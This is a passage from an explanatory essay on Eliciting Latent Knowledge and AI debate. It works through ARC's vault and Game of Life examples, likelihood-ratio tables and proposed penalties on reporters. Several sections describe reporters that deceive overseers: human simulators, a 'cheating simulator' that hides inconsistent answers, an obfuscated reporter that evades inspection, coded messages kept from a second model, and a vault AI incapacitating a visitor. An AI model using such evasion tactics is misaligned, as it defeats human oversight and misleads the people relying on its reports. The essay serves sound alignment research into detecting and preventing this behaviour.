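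The exchange uses "obfuscated" in two senses. In Barnes and Christiano's problem, neither debater can find the flaw in an argument. In Xu's version of the vault, a barrister may know which fragment is about the diamond but be unable to prove it to the human. Solving the first problem would not necessarily help with the second.

Debate can also work without a short proof. In the prime-counting game, the judge has no short proof of the total but can test the last number in dispute. The barristers can also narrow their dispute, perhaps to whether a single node represents the diamond, but the human can't settle that by looking at the node. Ray's expectation is reasonable for thefts that leave the human something to check, while Xu's objection applies when the barristers disagree only about what the computation means.

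Ray preferred to avoid the translation problem by building systems whose reasoning people can follow from the start. Another participant in the thread objected that a capable model of the world has to be enormous and contain concepts that no human has thought of. Ray conceded that a rule against such concepts would have a large drawback, but saw no proof that it would make general intelligence impossible. Xu raised the same drawback in another comment, saying that forcing the predictor to use human concepts might rule out others that make its reasoning much more efficient.

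### Arguments made of video

In the discussion of ARC's contest, announced in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one participant proposed a reporter that takes a human belief, such as "The diamond is in the vault", and returns the truthful argument most likely to change it. To guarantee truthfulness, the reporter could show only a video rendering of what happens in the vault, from a camera angle of its choice, without adding misleading commentary. The restriction resembles the one in the early experiment with handwritten digits.

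Another participant replied with a counterexample in which the predictor learns to deceive in a way that none of the observations available to the reporter would reveal. The reporter then has nothing convincing to show the human, who approves the plan. If the predictor can keep its deception out of the observations that humans have, it should also be able to keep it out of the reporter's.

The reply is strongest if the video is a forecast of what a real camera will record. The reporter has then only gained more sensors, which a thief can also fool. But the proposal might mean a view from a point where no camera exists. To draw that view, the reporter would have to turn the predictor's internal state into a picture of where things really are, and people could check its pictures against reality only in cases they already understood. A renderer that drew what a human would expect to see might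 pass all those checks. The aliens in ARC's comparison provide a working renderer with their code, but the vault's owner would have to train one and would face the same choice between a direct translator and a human simulator.

### What an unverifiable reading is worth

This example uses invented numbers to show how much an argument about internals can move a judge. The vault's AI has proposed a plan, and the predicted footage shows the diamond on its pedestal, partly obscured by glare. The judge thinks there is a 95% chance the diamond will be safe. The plan will actually end with the diamond stolen. Both debaters know this, and both can read the predictor's activations.

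The honest debater points to an active feature and says it represents theft, while the other debater says it represents glare. People have staged thefts to learn what such features mean, but the actors all carried bright torches, so theft and glare always occurred together, and on quiet nights there was neither. Both labels therefore fit every case that humans could check.

To update on this exchange, the judge needs the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing the exchange if the diamond will be stolen divided by the probability of hearing it if the diamond will be safe. The predictor presumably has one feature for theft and another for glare, and the two have identical records in the staged cases. If the diamond were going to be safe, the visible glare would activate the glare feature, and a debater arguing for theft could point to it and call it a theft feature. The judge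 would hear the same exchange either way, so the ratio is 1 and the probability of "safe" stays at 95%.

Suppose there is also a scale under the pedestal, and the predictor forecasts both its readings and the footage. The honest debater follows the theft through the predictor's activations and notices that the scale will briefly read too low while the thief swaps the diamond for a fake. It tells the judge to look up the forecast for that moment. If a low reading is 50 times as likely during a theft as on a night when the diamond is safe, seeing one lowers the odds of "safe" from 19 to 1 to 19 to 50, which is a probability of 19/69, or about 28%.

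Suppose also that each debater's reward equals the final probability the judge gives to its answer. With a likelihood ratio of L in favour of theft, the judge's probability of "safe" is 19/(19 + L).

| Likelihood ratio for theft | Judge's final chance of "safe" | Reward for arguing "stolen" | Reward for arguing "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (disputed feature) | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 79% | 0.21 | 0.79 |
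| 19 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 (low reading on the scale) | 28% | 0.72 | 0.28 |

When the honest debater's only evidence is the disputed feature, training rewards the false answer. A debater that may choose its side learns to say "safe". One that has to argue "stolen" earns no more by reading the feature correctly than by making up a label for it. Adding the scale reverses the incentive, because saying "stolen" then earns more than saying "safe", and the debater has to understand the predictor to find the scale's reading.

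The evidence the honest debater needs depends on how sure the judge was at the start. A judge who began 99% sure of "safe" would still be about 66% sure after seeing the low reading, so the honest debater would lose. Very good fakes are dangerous partly because they raise the judge's initial confidence in "safe".

### When every sensor agrees

If a thief slides in a fake of the same weight while taking the diamond out, there is no low reading to find. When every forecast reading would be the same with or without the theft, the likelihood ratio returns to 1, however well the debaters understand the predictor. The vault's planner may also steer towards such cases, because plans that disturb the scale score badly once the judge starts consulting it. It might learn to fool extra cameras in the same way. Sending a person to look doesn't solve the problem in ARC's worst case, because the person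 is one more sensor. Christiano and colleagues imagine the vault's AI incapacitating the visitor and writing the report itself.

People disagree about whether a theft could defeat every possible check. Ramana Kumar, another participant in the forum discussions, suggested training a system to propose experiments that would expose tampering. A person would have to be able to carry out each experiment and confidently expect a particular result. If the actual result would differ, something about the situation is not as it seems.

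Xu replied with a dilemma. If the system can propose any experiment, it can always surprise the person, even when there has been no tampering, because it knows more about the world. For example, it might suggest mixing a thousand chemicals that it knows will produce self-replicating clumps of protein, while the person expects nothing to happen. But if people restrict the experiments enough to exclude such tricks, the remaining experiments will miss some tampering.

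Kumar was not yet convinced that such tampering exists, because beliefs about which world we are in should affect what we expect to experience. Kumar did accept that some observations may be impossible to make because nobody can carry out the interventions they require. For example, someone might have to disable tiny robots that filter what reaches the sensors before seeing the diamond properly. Kumar also pointed out that the scheme is dangerous because collecting data to train the proposer would require carrying out the vault's plans first.

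Kumar may well be right that a stolen diamond always makes some measurable difference somewhere, but an honest debater has to point to a difference that the judge can check before approving the plan. In the example with the scale, the predictor also has to forecast that difference.

### The builder's replies

ARC judges methods by the worst case, so it does not claim that debate would fail on the systems people build. Christiano and colleagues thought language models might think mostly in human concepts that researchers have not yet found. They also called the optimistic stories about how familiar AI reasoning will be "plausible", but did not think anyone knew enough to rely on them. If those stories are true, it might be fairly easy to confirm a debater's claim about what a feature represents.

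ARC reports that people who expect alignment to work out in practice seem to hold one of two hopes. Some expect ELK to be easy even for very capable systems, perhaps because a reporter trained on easy questions will keep giving honest answers to hard ones. Others accept that ELK will be a problem for superintelligent systems but hope to train only weaker ones, which could then help solve alignment for the stronger ones. They would train the weaker systems with methods such as debate that break tasks into pieces humans can understand, and might add interpretability to reduce the risk of deception. Debate with internal inspection fits this second hope closely, since it also combines debate with interpretability.

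ARC objects to the second hope because a method that works only while AI systems cannot outsmart humans may stop working soon after they become superhuman in important areas. There may be little warning and too little time to develop a replacement. Even so, ARC does not dismiss debate for weaker systems. It argues that knowing where ELK fails would help people judge how far they can trust debate.

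Christiano and colleagues at ARC say that if someone handed them a powerful AI with unrealistically little time to prepare, they would push debate and amplification as far as possible to improve human understanding. They thought this might have a good chance of catching many bad reporters, especially if they used deliberately tricky cases. They would also train a variety of reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. They thought these measures could plausibly work for ontology mismatch and other straightforward cases, but would almost certainly break down for models large enough to have learned to run their own searches for solutions.

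The argument for heeding a single alarmed reporter does not carry over to debate. A reporter that announces a theft no human would have suspected is probably not simulating a human, so people should listen to it even if the other reporters disagree. Christiano and colleagues warn that this reasoning fails as soon as training rewards any reporter for saying frightening things. Barrister_Disapprove earns its reward this way. Its alarm alone is therefore weak evidence of a theft, and the human needs other evidence, such as the reading from the scale.

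Later work on debate also relies on conditions beyond good play. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarises its safety case sketch by saying that debate solves outer alignment when developers add exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. Outer alignment means finding a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise. If ARC's argument is correct, at least one of those conditions must already include a solution to ELK for systems whose concepts differ from ours. Good human input is the most likely one, since a judge who cannot tell whether a feature represents theft or glare cannot reliably reward the debater who is right. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at perhaps 50%.

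## A dispute over translation in the Game of Life

The vault example does not specify the predictor's concepts, so it is hard to say exactly what a debater would be translating. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues replace the vault with John Conway's Game of Life, a world small enough to write out in full. It is a grid of cells, each live or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and a dead cell with exactly three comes to life. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

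The predictor has learned these rules. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the sensor readings so far, and uses the rest to forecast the next readings. The humans see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they explain these numbers by imagining objects.

| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
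|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays into it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays into it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6–8 | Flickers | Active decays into it on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
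| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

"Active" and "Stable" are catch-all terms for counts that the humans find confusing. D is what players of the game call a glider. After four steps in empty space, its five live cells form the same shape again, one cell further along the diagonal. The humans don't know this, because nobody in their world has ever seen a cell.

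### Two routes to an answer

Suppose someone asks how likely it is that there is a D at a certain place and time. In shortened form, the two reporters work as follows:

```
intended_translator(histories, object, place, time):
    pattern = cell_pattern_for(object)
    return total probability of the histories
           that have this pattern at that place and time

human_simulator(histories, object, place, time):
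    answer = 0
    for each history:
        counts = block_counts(history)
        beliefs = human_inference(counts)
        answer += P(history) × P(object there | beliefs)
    return answer
```

The translator has to know which cells make up a D, whereas the simulator needs only the counts.

An earlier forum post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, expresses the same contrast in symbols. Let s′ be a state of the world as the AI represents it, and s a state as the human does. The intended dictionary, c, maps each s′ directly to an s. The indirect one, c\*, goes through the observations:

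c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

Here O(s) is what a human expects to observe in state s, and O′(s′) is what the AI expects to be observable in s′. If someone has faked the observations, c maps the faked state to the human's idea of a fake, while c\* maps it to the human's idea of the real thing.

### Adding two debaters

Christiano and colleagues present this example without debaters. The extension that follows adds two, who can read every cell in the predictor's grid. To isolate the question of translation, suppose the judge also gets a trustworthy printout of the cells.

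One block contains five live cells and the blocks around it contain none. From these counts, the judge thinks the block contains a D. The five cells actually form a boat, a pattern that never moves. The honest debater says there is no D and offers a dictionary in which "D" means a glider. The other debater says there is one and offers a dictionary in which "D" means a glider or a boat. The judge can see that the cells form a boat but doesn't know whether a boat is a D.

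The humans have labelled many cases in which they followed a lone group of five until it moved diagonally into another block. All of these were gliders, and none of the labelled cases contained a boat. Both dictionaries therefore reproduce every label. Write H for the honest dictionary and R for its rival. By Bayes' rule,

P(H | labels) / P(R | labels) = [P(labels | H) / P(labels | R)] × [P(H) / P(R)].

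The first ratio on the right is 1 because both dictionaries fit the labels perfectly, so the judge ends with the same preference he or she started with. A judge who starts out thinking R is twice as likely as H will still think so after seeing a million more labelled gliders.

Better feedback of the same kind would not help either. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers have no measurements of sunshine, so they can't reward answers about sunshine for being true.

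The theorem does not rule out debate with internal inspection, because a judge who can see cells has evidence beyond behaviour. But inspection has to give the judge a reason to prefer one dictionary, since the labels don't. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about interpretability research. When familiar concepts correspond to complicated functions of a model's internals, researchers have to choose among many interpretations, partly by judging whether the concept they were looking for comes from the interpretation rather than the model. Such judgements amount to a regulariser, a penalty that makes training prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The judge's prior plays the same role in the debate over the boat. If people could fully define the right checks and penalties, they would have a plausible solution to ELK.

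### Why small patterns favour the honest debater

The honest debater can avoid the argument about dictionaries. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it leaves a 1,000 by 1,000 block within about 4,000 steps, whereas a boat stays where it is. The debater can tell the judge to look up the predictor's forecast of the counts after that time. The judge can check this pointer without knowing which pattern is a D.

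Even if the judge must choose between the dictionaries without a forecast, the honest debater has a good argument, because its dictionary is shorter. A glider fits in a three-by-three square, so nine bits can describe it, one for each cell. A boat also fits in such a square, so "glider or boat" takes about eighteen bits. If the judge halves a dictionary's prior probability for every extra bit, the odds are 2⁹, or 512 to 1, in favour of the honest dictionary. The honest debater can also point out that the boat is an arbitrary exception, since deleting it leaves a shorter dictionary that fits the same labels.

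A debater who wanted to deny that a real glider was a D might propose an equally arbitrary rule, such as "a glider, unless cell 33004 is live". Competition helps because a judge might not notice such a clause among thousands of entries, but the opponent has a strong incentive to look for it.

A cleverer liar would define a D as whatever produces counts from which a human would infer a D, instead of listing patterns. This dictionary is the human simulator, and it has no arbitrary exception for the opponent to expose. But it needs a full account of how humans think objects behave, which takes far more than nine bits. As long as patterns are small, a judge who prefers short dictionaries will choose the honest one.

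### What changes as patterns grow

If the object is large, forecasting the counts may no longer expose a fake. A boat can't follow a glider into the next block, but with more cells, an adversary could build something that keeps the counts right indefinitely. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a working note from a week's research with Christiano, describes an example in which humans see counts for blocks of 10⁷ by 10⁷ cells, once every 10⁸ steps. They recognise "still life", which doesn't change, and "soup", which changes unpredictably.

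These humans want to know whether a region is empty, so they send a glider through it and see whether the glider comes out. They build thick walls of still life to protect the glider. An adversary turns part of a wall into soup that regulates its own cell count to keep looking like still life. The soup can get through the wall and push the glider off course, and the humans will trust a spoiled experiment. The honest answer is that the wall has turned into soup, but the human simulator would report that it is intact.

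Large patterns also affect the argument from simplicity. Christiano and colleagues assume that the translator has to store every cell of an object's pattern, so its length grows in proportion to the cell count. The simulator stores only the rules by which humans expect the object to behave, and those grow more slowly. For example, the rule "moves diagonally" is the same length however many cells a spaceship contains. The working note suggests that the simulator may add even less length than this, because a model that answers questions in human terms must already have learned how humans see the world.

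These invented figures show how the advantage could shift from the translator to the simulator as patterns grow. The translator needs one bit for each of the n cells in a pattern. The simulator needs 1,000 bits for the human's model of the world, plus 10√n bits for details of how the object behaves.

| Cells in the pattern | Translator, in bits | Simulator, in bits | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 1,030 | Translator |
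| 400 | 400 | 1,200 | Translator |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,400 | Simulator |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | Simulator |

The two dictionaries are equally long at about 1,370 cells. Above that number, a judge who prefers short dictionaries favours the wrong one. Competition makes this worse, because the dishonest debater can truthfully point out that its dictionary is shorter, fits every label and contains no arbitrary exceptions. The honest debater knows which dictionary is right but has the weaker case by the judge's standard.

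This argument isn't conclusive. A pattern made of repeated parts has a much shorter description than a list of its cells, and the honest debater could offer that instead. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* claims that the indirect route is simpler, but adds that "the whole argument feels kind of shaky". One reason for doubt is that c and the AI's model together reveal most of the human's model, so the bits used for c might save bits elsewhere. But under ARC's standard, an opponent of debate needs to show only one plausible world in which the wrong dictionary is shorter.

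### Penalties on length and time

A judge could prefer one dictionary to another for reasons other than length. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that might make training prefer the translator, and find a counterexample to each. They assume a reporter trained without an opponent, which leaves open whether an opponent's challenge in a debate would remove the counterexamples.

The obvious penalty is on complexity. Developers could make it more effective by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the Ds are. The translator would then need the pattern for only one object, while the simulator would still need most of the human's model. Yet if the pattern is large enough, describing it could take more space than the whole human model.

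If the honest dictionary only looks long, an opponent can help, because it has an incentive to find a shorter version and the judge can check that this version still fits the labels. The shorter version might describe an object by a few properties that only the right pattern has. Christiano and colleagues suggest something similar for diamonds, which could be identified as a rare arrangement of particles that is hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle. It is difficult to state the properties so that the human simulator doesn't satisfy them too. If the honest dictionary really is longer, the opponent can't shorten it, and the complexity penalty still favours the simulator.

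Penalising computation time looks more promising. The predictor has already computed what is happening, so the translator can look up the answer, while the simulator has to redo a human's reasoning from the observations. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, looking up an answer may mean reading many of them. In the Game of Life, the translator has to compare every cell of a pattern with the grid. Christiano and colleagues assume that larger objects are observed more coarsely, so the work of human inference grows more slowly than the translator's. If the training questions need only easy inferences, the simulator can be faster.

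Harder questions might restore the translator's advantage, but not every hard question would work. A human could not infer the contents of an encrypted message, but the predictor probably couldn't either. Training needs cases in which the predictor has the answer, a human would have to work hard to infer it, and people can confirm it independently. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone might assemble such cases, and they thought this approach was much more promising than the ones they had considered earlier.

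An opponent could help here if developers rewarded it for finding inputs on which a simulator is slow or wrong, including situations that people set up themselves and so understand. The judge could then check both the answer and the time taken without knowing what any cell means. Honesty might not even need to be the fastest policy. Christiano and colleagues would be happy if the fastest reporter had to contain a translator, because people might then be able to extract the translator. But this all depends on finding enough hard cases with answers that people can confirm, because without such an answer the opponent is back to arguing about which translation is correct.

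### Penalising what the predictor computes last

Another way to catch the simulator is to look at when the predictor computes the information the simulator uses. The predictor works out the cells first and adds them up into block counts at the end. A reporter that uses the counts to report whether there is a D is therefore suspicious. Christiano and colleagues propose penalizing a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the values it reads, as well as for its own computation.

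Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen in the vault, takes the diamond and leaves. Much later, the screen rips and the camera records it. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the end of the video, because the simulator's answer depends on whether a human would eventually notice something wrong.

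The counterexample is a robber who tampers perfectly with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, and who will steal it only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the camera will show a safe diamond whatever happens, so a human is certain to believe the diamond is safe even though it may still be stolen. A bad reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can show that either the diamond will be safe or a human will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves time in training without reducing accuracy, training may favour it. The reporter will then report that the diamond is safe before the predictor has computed whether it is.

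An opponent could show the judge that the reporter answered a question about step 500 after the predictor had computed only the first 100 steps. But an honest reporter can also answer early, since a glider in empty space at step 100 will predictably still exist at step 500. The judge therefore has to know whether the early answer is based on what will happen to the glider or on what the humans will see.

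In the Game of Life, the humans know how to calculate the counts from the cells, so a shortcut that openly refers to the counts is easy to expose. A neural network might instead represent "a human will believe this" in activations that nobody has labelled. The opponent's evidence would then be an interpretation of those activations. So the challenge fixes this penalty only when the bad reporter's use of human beliefs is visible without translation.

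### Penalising a dictionary that fits too many predictors

Christiano and colleagues also propose penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. A translator depends on the details of a particular predictor. For example, it might tell whether there is a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and it would produce gibberish if someone rearranged the predictor. A human simulator keeps working as long as it can find the video, so it would work with more predictors and receive a larger penalty.

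A bad reporter can get around this by quickly checking the predictor before each answer and giving nonsense answers if it isn't the one the reporter expects. An opponent could expose the trick. The judge could then delete the check, see that the answers about the actual predictor stay the same, and conclude that the check served only to reduce the penalty.

That would not be enough to make the penalty work in the Game of Life. A rule of this kind has to specify what happens to a live cell and to a dead one for each number of live neighbours from zero to eight. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices, and so 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules. Even a simulator that worked with all of them would incur a penalty of only 18 bits. In the invented figures above, the simulator for a pattern of 1,600 cells is 200 bits shorter than the translator, so it would still have an advantage of 182 bits after the penalty.

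This calculation leaves out the predictor's knowledge of how the grid starts, which could take many more bits to describe. Christiano and colleagues note the same complication in the real world, where a predictor needs to know both the laws of physics and that the world contains people. They doubt that this makes the penalty work, but leave the question open.

### Asking what caused the counts

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later tried to identify gliders by what they explain. *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) describes scientists with two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when it detects a live cell, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on only 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%. The scientists suspect something is travelling between the sensors.

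The scientists train a model to predict the readings and search it for an argument that explains the correlation. One simple argument is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance, meet no obstacle, and pass both sensors. To test whether a new pair of readings comes from a glider, the scientists check whether those events occurred in the model. A machine that faked the readings would fail this test even if the readings looked convincing, so a judge has a reason to reject the fake that doesn't depend on the length of a dictionary.

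The correlation may have several causes, though, and a full explanation of it would include the fakes. ARC first hoped that the simplest argument that explained most of the correlation would leave the fakes out. It judged this better than other ways of regularising a reporter, but did not think it would always work. It then turned to a test that flags a new case as suspicious if any argument explains the correlation in the training data without covering that case.

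In a debate, the opponent would naturally search for such an argument, but it could always find one. Suppose that in the new case cell 33004 is live, which was rare in training. The opponent splits the original argument into cases where the cell is live and cases where it is dead, then drops the live cases. The remaining argument still explains nearly all the training data but doesn't cover the new case, so the opponent can cast doubt on an ordinary glider.

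ARC hoped to exclude splits that depend on a condition the argument never uses. In the Game of Life, the honest debater could ask the judge to change cell 33004, rerun the rules and see that the glider still travels from A to B. This answers the objection about an irrelevant cell, but some unusual conditions are relevant. If the glider came from a glider gun, a pattern that emits one glider after another, changing the gun's cells might prevent the glider from appearing. The glider would be real, but if the training data contained no guns, the judge would still have to decide whether this glider counts as a D.

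## Rival reporters and consistency checks

In the argument over the boat, the judge had to choose between two dictionaries. Competition could also help without requiring this choice. If several reporters answer many questions about one predictor, a judge who has no idea what its activations mean can still notice when the answers are inconsistent.

### A debate among reporters

A proposal called counterfactual debate combines rivalry with this kind of cross-checking. It trains several reporters at once, each containing a structural causal model made up of a diagram of what causes what and a function for each variable that computes it from its causes. The designers supply the diagram, assuming they know how the data arises, and each reporter learns its own functions. Two reporters might therefore agree that a robber can affect the camera but disagree about how.

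All the reporters receive the sensor data and some of the predictor's activations, and they argue for and against hypothetical scenarios in a zero-sum game. Each move must explain how much a particular feature of the activations matters to the prediction. The debate produces a modified internal state that reflects these arguments. The judge compares the forecast from this state with the original forecast and with what happened, then rewards the reporters. The judge never has to read an activation. But in the vault, people would usually learn what happened from the camera, so a theft hidden by a perfectly faked image would count as a safe diamond here too.

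The designers predict that human simulators will take longer to agree with one another than direct translators will, and they give four reasons. One is that if reporters see only the predictor's later layers, they get its conclusions about the diamond without the machinery it uses to model other things, such as people. The designers argue that a simulator would then have to build its own model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues doubted that measures of this kind would work, because a reporter that builds its own model of humans can still be simpler than an honest one. The restriction may even backfire. The predictor works out the video last, so the later layers contain what a simulator needs, while a translator may need values from earlier layers.

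The designers also expect the reporters to learn different models of a human, because they start training from different random settings and have opposed rewards. Translators can still agree, since they all read the same predictor. Simulating is also harder than translating, because a translator looks up its answer while a simulator has to find a false one that no rival can refute. Finally, rivals can ask about hypothetical cases chosen to expose contradictions.

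These handicaps may be too small. In the designers' example, answering hypothetical questions, responding to objections and agreeing on a false story each multiply a simulator's computation by ten. A simulator that started out 10²⁰ times smaller than the translator would still have the advantage.

### An easy story to agree on

The claim about diversity looks weak. Every reporter gets the same observations, and training on the same people's labels pushes every simulator towards the same model of how people interpret them. Reporters trained from different starting points can differ internally and still give the same answers. Opposed rewards don't obviously change this, because a reporter that departs from what people would believe still has to persuade a judge who shares those beliefs.

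Simulators would probably disagree when people are unsure, such as when footage has a lot of glare. When a fake is good enough to convince everyone, it is obvious what a human would believe, so the simulators would agree. Checking for disagreement would therefore miss the thefts that matter most. The designers concede that if the simulators converge on nearly identical models of a human, the debate is no better than a single reporter.

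One honest reporter among the simulators would change this, since it alone would report the theft. In its contest results, ARC argues that requiring reporters to agree can help only if some of them are already direct translators, and that including even one translator would provide most of the benefit. If training already favours simulators, selecting for agreement favours them further. The judge would also have to recognise the translator, and a single reporter's dissent is weak evidence when the rules reward dissent, as they do with Barrister_Disapprove.

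### Comparing answers across cases

Comparing one reporter's answers about many cases may be more promising than comparing several reporters' answers about one case. Christiano and colleagues propose penalising a reporter when its answers form a pattern that makes more sense as human guesswork than as a description of the world. In the simplest example, two cases involve almost the same actions and footage, but tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably a simulator.

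In their more detailed example, the vault's computer repeatedly accesses one location in memory. This looks harmless but can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera. The predictor correctly assigns a 49% chance to tampering after this action and a 1% chance to the vault stopping the robber. Either event makes the diamond look safe, so it looks safe about half the time. People don't understand the action and put both chances at 1%.

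When the forecast shows a safe-looking diamond, a simulator reasons as a person would that either someone tampered with the camera or the vault stopped the robber, and that the two seem equally likely. The table compares its answers with those of a translator and of a simulator that has learned to cheat. The cheating simulator's figures are a worked illustration.

| After the memory access | Direct translator | Human simulator | Cheating simulator |
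|---|---|---|---|
| Reports tampering | 49% | 25% | 29.3% |
| Reports a safe diamond | 1% | 25% | 29.3% |
| Reports both | 0.5% | At most 0.5% | 8.6% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 0.5% | 6% | 8.6% |

The ordinary simulator almost never reports both events, because either one is enough to explain the footage. People can discover this pattern by questioning the reporter about many cases, without knowing what the memory access does. In a real vault, the two events might exclude each other anyway, for instance if the vault had the resources for only one. But Christiano and colleagues expect the negative correlation to be even stronger in the simulator's answers than in reality.

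A debater could use this check against a rival by searching for an action like the memory access and showing the judge the suspicious pattern in the rival's answers, which the judge could then check. Access to the predictor's activations might help the debater find such actions sooner.

The counterexample is a reporter, the cheating simulator, that learns to look consistent. It starts with the simulator's answers, searches for correlations that would expose it, and adjusts its answers to remove them without changing its predictions about what people will see. In the table, it reports the two events together exactly as often as chance would produce, so the correlation that would have exposed it is gone. The diamond still looks safe half the time, but the reporter says it is safe about 29 times as often as it really is.

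To cheat like this, the reporter has to know in which direction people are wrong about each action. Learning this by running the full predictor on many cases could take more computation than translating honestly. But suppose an intermediate model of the world, twice the size of the human's, reveals most of the errors that the predictor would. If the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human's model, running the intermediate model many times takes almost no computation by comparison.

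Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. But they call their argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some check gives honest translation a large computational advantage. Rivals might make cheating take more computation by looking for correlations that a cheating reporter failed to remove. If all the cheating reporters remove correlations in the same simple way, however, they will produce the same figures, leaving no discrepancies for rivals to point out.

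Another check from ARC's contest is that a small change in the world should not produce a large change in the answers. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera in ten attempts, each faster than the last, and only the tenth is too fast for the camera to catch. A translator gives similar answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a simulator reports a theft in each of the first nine and a safe diamond in the tenth.

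A debater could show this sequence to the judge, who would see at once why the last answer is suspicious, provided the judge understands the trick well enough to see that the attempts are alike. For a trick that nobody understands, the debater would have to measure similarity by the predictor's activations, and ARC points out that similar activations can describe very different worlds. For example, if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting "not" changes the activations only slightly but reverses the belief.

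### Hypothetical questions and second models

Some contest entries tried to make hypothetical questions precise. People choose a hypothetical, such as "the door was locked", and find the smallest change to the predictor's activations that makes the reporter say it is true. They then rerun the rest of the predictor and check whether the reporter's other answers make sense.

ARC's counterexample is a reporter that monitors one part of the activations for interference. It simulates a human as usual unless it finds some, in which case it treats the interference as a coded description of the hypothetical and answers as a human imagining that situation would. A tiny change can encode the hypothetical, so the search for the smallest change selects it, and the follow-up answers all sound reasonable. Counterfactual debate depends on similar questions, so it may be vulnerable to a similar trick.

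A rival that could read the reporter's internals might detect the monitoring. Several entries had a second model read the reporter's activations and try to predict human behaviour from them. If the second model succeeds, the reporter probably contains a model of human reasoning, and training can penalise the reporter for it. This setup is close to debate with internal inspection.

ARC's counterexample is a human simulator obfuscated so that its internals are useless for predicting people. Researchers widely consider it plausible that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can do anything with it except run it, and ARC notes that much weaker scrambling would defeat these entries. If a plain simulator is far simpler and faster than a translator, a scrambled one can be too, so a preference for simple, fast reporters would not rule it out. Training could also produce a debater that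 evades inspection in the same way.

Other entries reward a reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, most often guessing the predictor's activations. This improves on rewarding answers for varying, because a reporter can vary its answers by using the predictor's state as a source of randomness. But the two models can develop a code. The reporter might hide information in its choice of words, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. ARC gave only honourable mentions to entries defeated by this simple trick, and prizes to those that blocked it, for example by restricting the range of answers and demanding consistency.

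Even then, a reporter might hide its message in its choice among the possible worlds that fit the footage. For example, if the footage doesn't settle whether anyone tampered with the camera, the reporter could give whichever answer carries the most information. A zero-sum debate removes the incentive for such a code, because neither debater gains by helping the other.

Many entries proposed AI assistance for the people who label the data, and some proposed debates to show where a simulator misleads them. ARC replied that its human simulator already represents the limit of a process in which each AI helps people train the next. A simulator of that whole process might be too slow or too complex for training to favor it, but showing this would require a new argument.

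### Witnesses who cannot confer

Detectives question suspects separately because a false story is harder to maintain when nobody knows what the others have said. Complexity theory has an exact version of this. With perfect play, the debates of Irving and colleagues let a polynomial-time judge settle any question in PSPACE. Two cooperating provers who cannot communicate during questioning let such a judge settle any question in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be confirmed in exponential time given the right evidence. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger.

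Suppose two provers claim that three colours are enough to colour a map so that no neighbouring countries match. The judge picks a border at random and asks one prover for the colour of a country on one side. The judge then asks the other prover about either the same country, where the answers must match, or its neighbour, where they must differ. If the provers could talk, they would choose colours to suit the questions. Because they are isolated, they have to agree on a colouring beforehand, and if no valid colouring exists, theirs fails at some border. On a map with exponentially many countries, the judge might never pick that border, so the full theorem uses questions designed to make any error show up often.

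A single prover hears every question and can compute the most convincing reply using polynomial memory. Christiano and colleagues mention isolated provers to explain why checks across many random cases might make honesty the easiest policy. They remark that, surprisingly, two cooperating provers who can't communicate are much more powerful than two competing ones. By this comparison, keeping the provers apart matters more to a consistency check than adding a rival.

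The comparison is limited because the judge of the map knows the rule that every valid colouring must obey, while the judge of the vault relies on ordinary human beliefs about how diamonds and cameras behave. If the fake is good enough, a report that all is well contradicts none of those beliefs. Two isolated human simulators can both give this report without communicating, because they learned the same one in training.

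### What cross-examination adds

Questioning copies of a debater separately gives debate some of this power. *Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues arrived at cross-examination while running debates between people at OpenAI in 2019. Dishonest debaters often won by being vague. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when the opponent disputed the sinking, and the ice plus the air when the opponent disputed the spill.

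Cross-examination prevents a debater from changing the meaning of a claim to suit each attack. The opponent can question a copy of the debater from the moment it made the claim, and that copy does not know which part of the argument the opponent will attack. If the copy commits to one meaning, the opponent attacks whichever step that meaning makes false. If different copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

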